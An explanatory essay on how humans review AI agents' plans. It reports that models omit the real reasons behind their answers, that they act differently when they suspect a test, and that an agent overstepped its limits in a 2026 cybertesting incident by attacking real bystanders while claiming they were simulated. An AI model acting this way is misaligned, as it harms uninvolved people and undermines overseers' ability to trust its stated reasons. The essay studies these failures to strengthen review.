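
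### How well stated reasons match real ones

Agents often give reasons for their steps, such as "I'll delete this table because nothing uses it." Many language models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it accurately reports what influenced the answer.

In a common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the hint is that a Stanford professor thinks a certain answer is right. If the model switches to that answer, the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

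In a 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Rates of mentioning the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

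In Young's study, a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking texts but only 28.6% of their answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, though a short answer may leave it out because it leaves out most things. Either way, a model writes a plan for the user, as it does an answer, so the plan may also omit reasons that appear in the model's thinking.

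These percentages are uncertain. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The omissions may also be fairly harmless. In a logic-puzzle experiment that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

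Imperfect reasoning can still be useful to a reviewer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends monitoring models' reasoning for signs that they intend to misbehave, but acknowledges that this misses some cases and may stop working as models change.

The hint tests are only indirect evidence about plans. They count only cases where a planted hint changed an answer, so they don't measure how often an agent's plan has an unstated purpose. Reviewers can also check a plan's steps without believing the explanation. If an agent gives a false reason for deleting a table, the deletion is still in the plan. But the tests are a reason for reviewers not to treat a plausible explanation as evidence that a step is safe. Before approving the deletion, they should search for programs that use the table.

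### How often models suspect a test

A team deciding how closely to review an agent's plans will probably look at how the agent behaved in safety tests. Those results are less informative if the agent realised it was being tested and behaved differently as a result.

Models now voice this suspicion much more often. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, did so in 10% to 15% of tests of its behaviour, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) summarises its tests of models before release. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

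A model may consider that it is being tested without being convinced of it, and how often models raise the possibility depends heavily on the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, gave models simulated cybersecurity tasks to see whether they would attack people uninvolved in the task. The earlier Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the task was for, it identified a test of this kind 45% of the time. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models voiced suspicion at "extremely low" rates in its tasks, but notes that models may be aware of a test without writing it down.

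Researchers can also measure whether models can recognise a test, regardless of how often they think of it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent runs, some from tests and some from real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined also distinguish tests from real use internally.

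It is less clear how much this changes what models do. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave well because it thinks somebody is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing real is at stake. There is some evidence for the first possibility. When Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to say it suspected a test, the model became more likely in some cases to misbehave in situations designed to tempt it.

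Anthropic also examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated tests of its behaviour. In 43% of the tests, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how treating a situation as a test changed the model's behaviour, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

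These studies didn't compare the plans agents write in tests with those they write in real use, and a model that suspects a test isn't necessarily hiding anything. The figures mainly weaken a good test record as evidence that an agent's plans will be sound in real use. They don't affect planting faulty steps to measure how many a human reviewer catches, because that tests the reviewer and not the agent. But a model reviewing plans might recognise the planted steps as a test.

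### The case for judging effects

One response is that reviewers can judge a step by what it will do, without knowing why the agent proposed it. A controller who found a command to switch off a spacecraft's attitude control on the way to Mars would refuse to send it, whether it was a colleague's typo or sabotage. Similarly, a reviewer doesn't need to work out whether an agent misunderstood the request or had some other aim before rejecting a plan that deletes the only backup.

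An incident in July 2026 gives this view some support. UK AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the model had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AI Security Institute cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it attempted an attack on people who had nothing to do with the test.

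Järviniemi and colleagues later recreated this case in a simulation. They edited the notes the model carries forward from its earlier work to add evidence that one of these people was real. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the attack. Six of the seven models they compared often continued in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Mythos 5 continued in every run they observed, even with 16 pieces of added evidence.

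So the models could recognise the harm when asked about it, but they didn't act on that knowledge while working. In plan review, someone who isn't in the middle of the task considers the question before anything has happened. The wording of the question mattered, though, because when the researchers asked only whether the person was real, the difference between answers and actions was clear in just three models. A reviewer would do better to ask who a step could harm than to ask about one fact and infer the rest.

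### Facts the reviewer doesn't have

The same incident also supports the opposite view, that judging a plan by its effects isn't enough. The attack would have been acceptable if its target had been part of the exercise. Mythos 5 often wrote that the person was simulated, and a reviewer who accepted this would have had little reason to object.

Its justifications were poor. For example, it inferred that the person was an AI because their software project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but people who use coding assistants have such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid justification in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the person was simulated.

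These errors differ from the mistakes that command review usually deals with because they all favoured carrying on. Random errors would sometimes have led the model to treat a simulated target as real and stop unnecessarily. Järviniemi and colleagues think the most likely cause is a bias towards completing the task, though they say their evidence is indirect. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, while its internal activity indicates that it is aware of overstepping. An agent can therefore give misleading reasons for a plan even when its only aim is to finish the work.

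Newer models may be better in this respect. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in this kind of test, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

Effects can also depend on a combination of steps. For example, an agent's plan on Monday might copy customers' addresses into a shared folder for the sales team. On Thursday, another plan gives an outside contractor access to the folder, because it also contains designs the contractor needs. Each plan is reasonable, and different people may approve them, but together they give the contractor the customers' addresses. Mars Global Surveyor failed in a similar way, when a routine command in November became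 dangerous because of an upload in June. A careful reviewer could notice the problem if both steps were in one plan, but when they are in separate plans, the reviewer needs to see what the folder contains now and who can open it.

Judging a plan by its effects works well when reviewers can find out for themselves what a step will do. If a dry run shows that a step would delete the live customer database, no explanation from the agent makes the deletion safe. This approach works much less well when the verdict depends on a fact that only the agent has supplied, such as that a database contains only test data. Knowing the agent's motive wouldn't settle that question either, because a well-intentioned agent can be wrong about which database it is connected to. Reviewers need to check the fact with a source other than the agent.

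Motives matter more when a plan leaves decisions to the agent. If the clinic's agent had proposed to "contact the patients most likely to miss their appointments", the manager might well have approved. The agent could then have sent those patients reminders or cancellations, depending on what it was trying to achieve.
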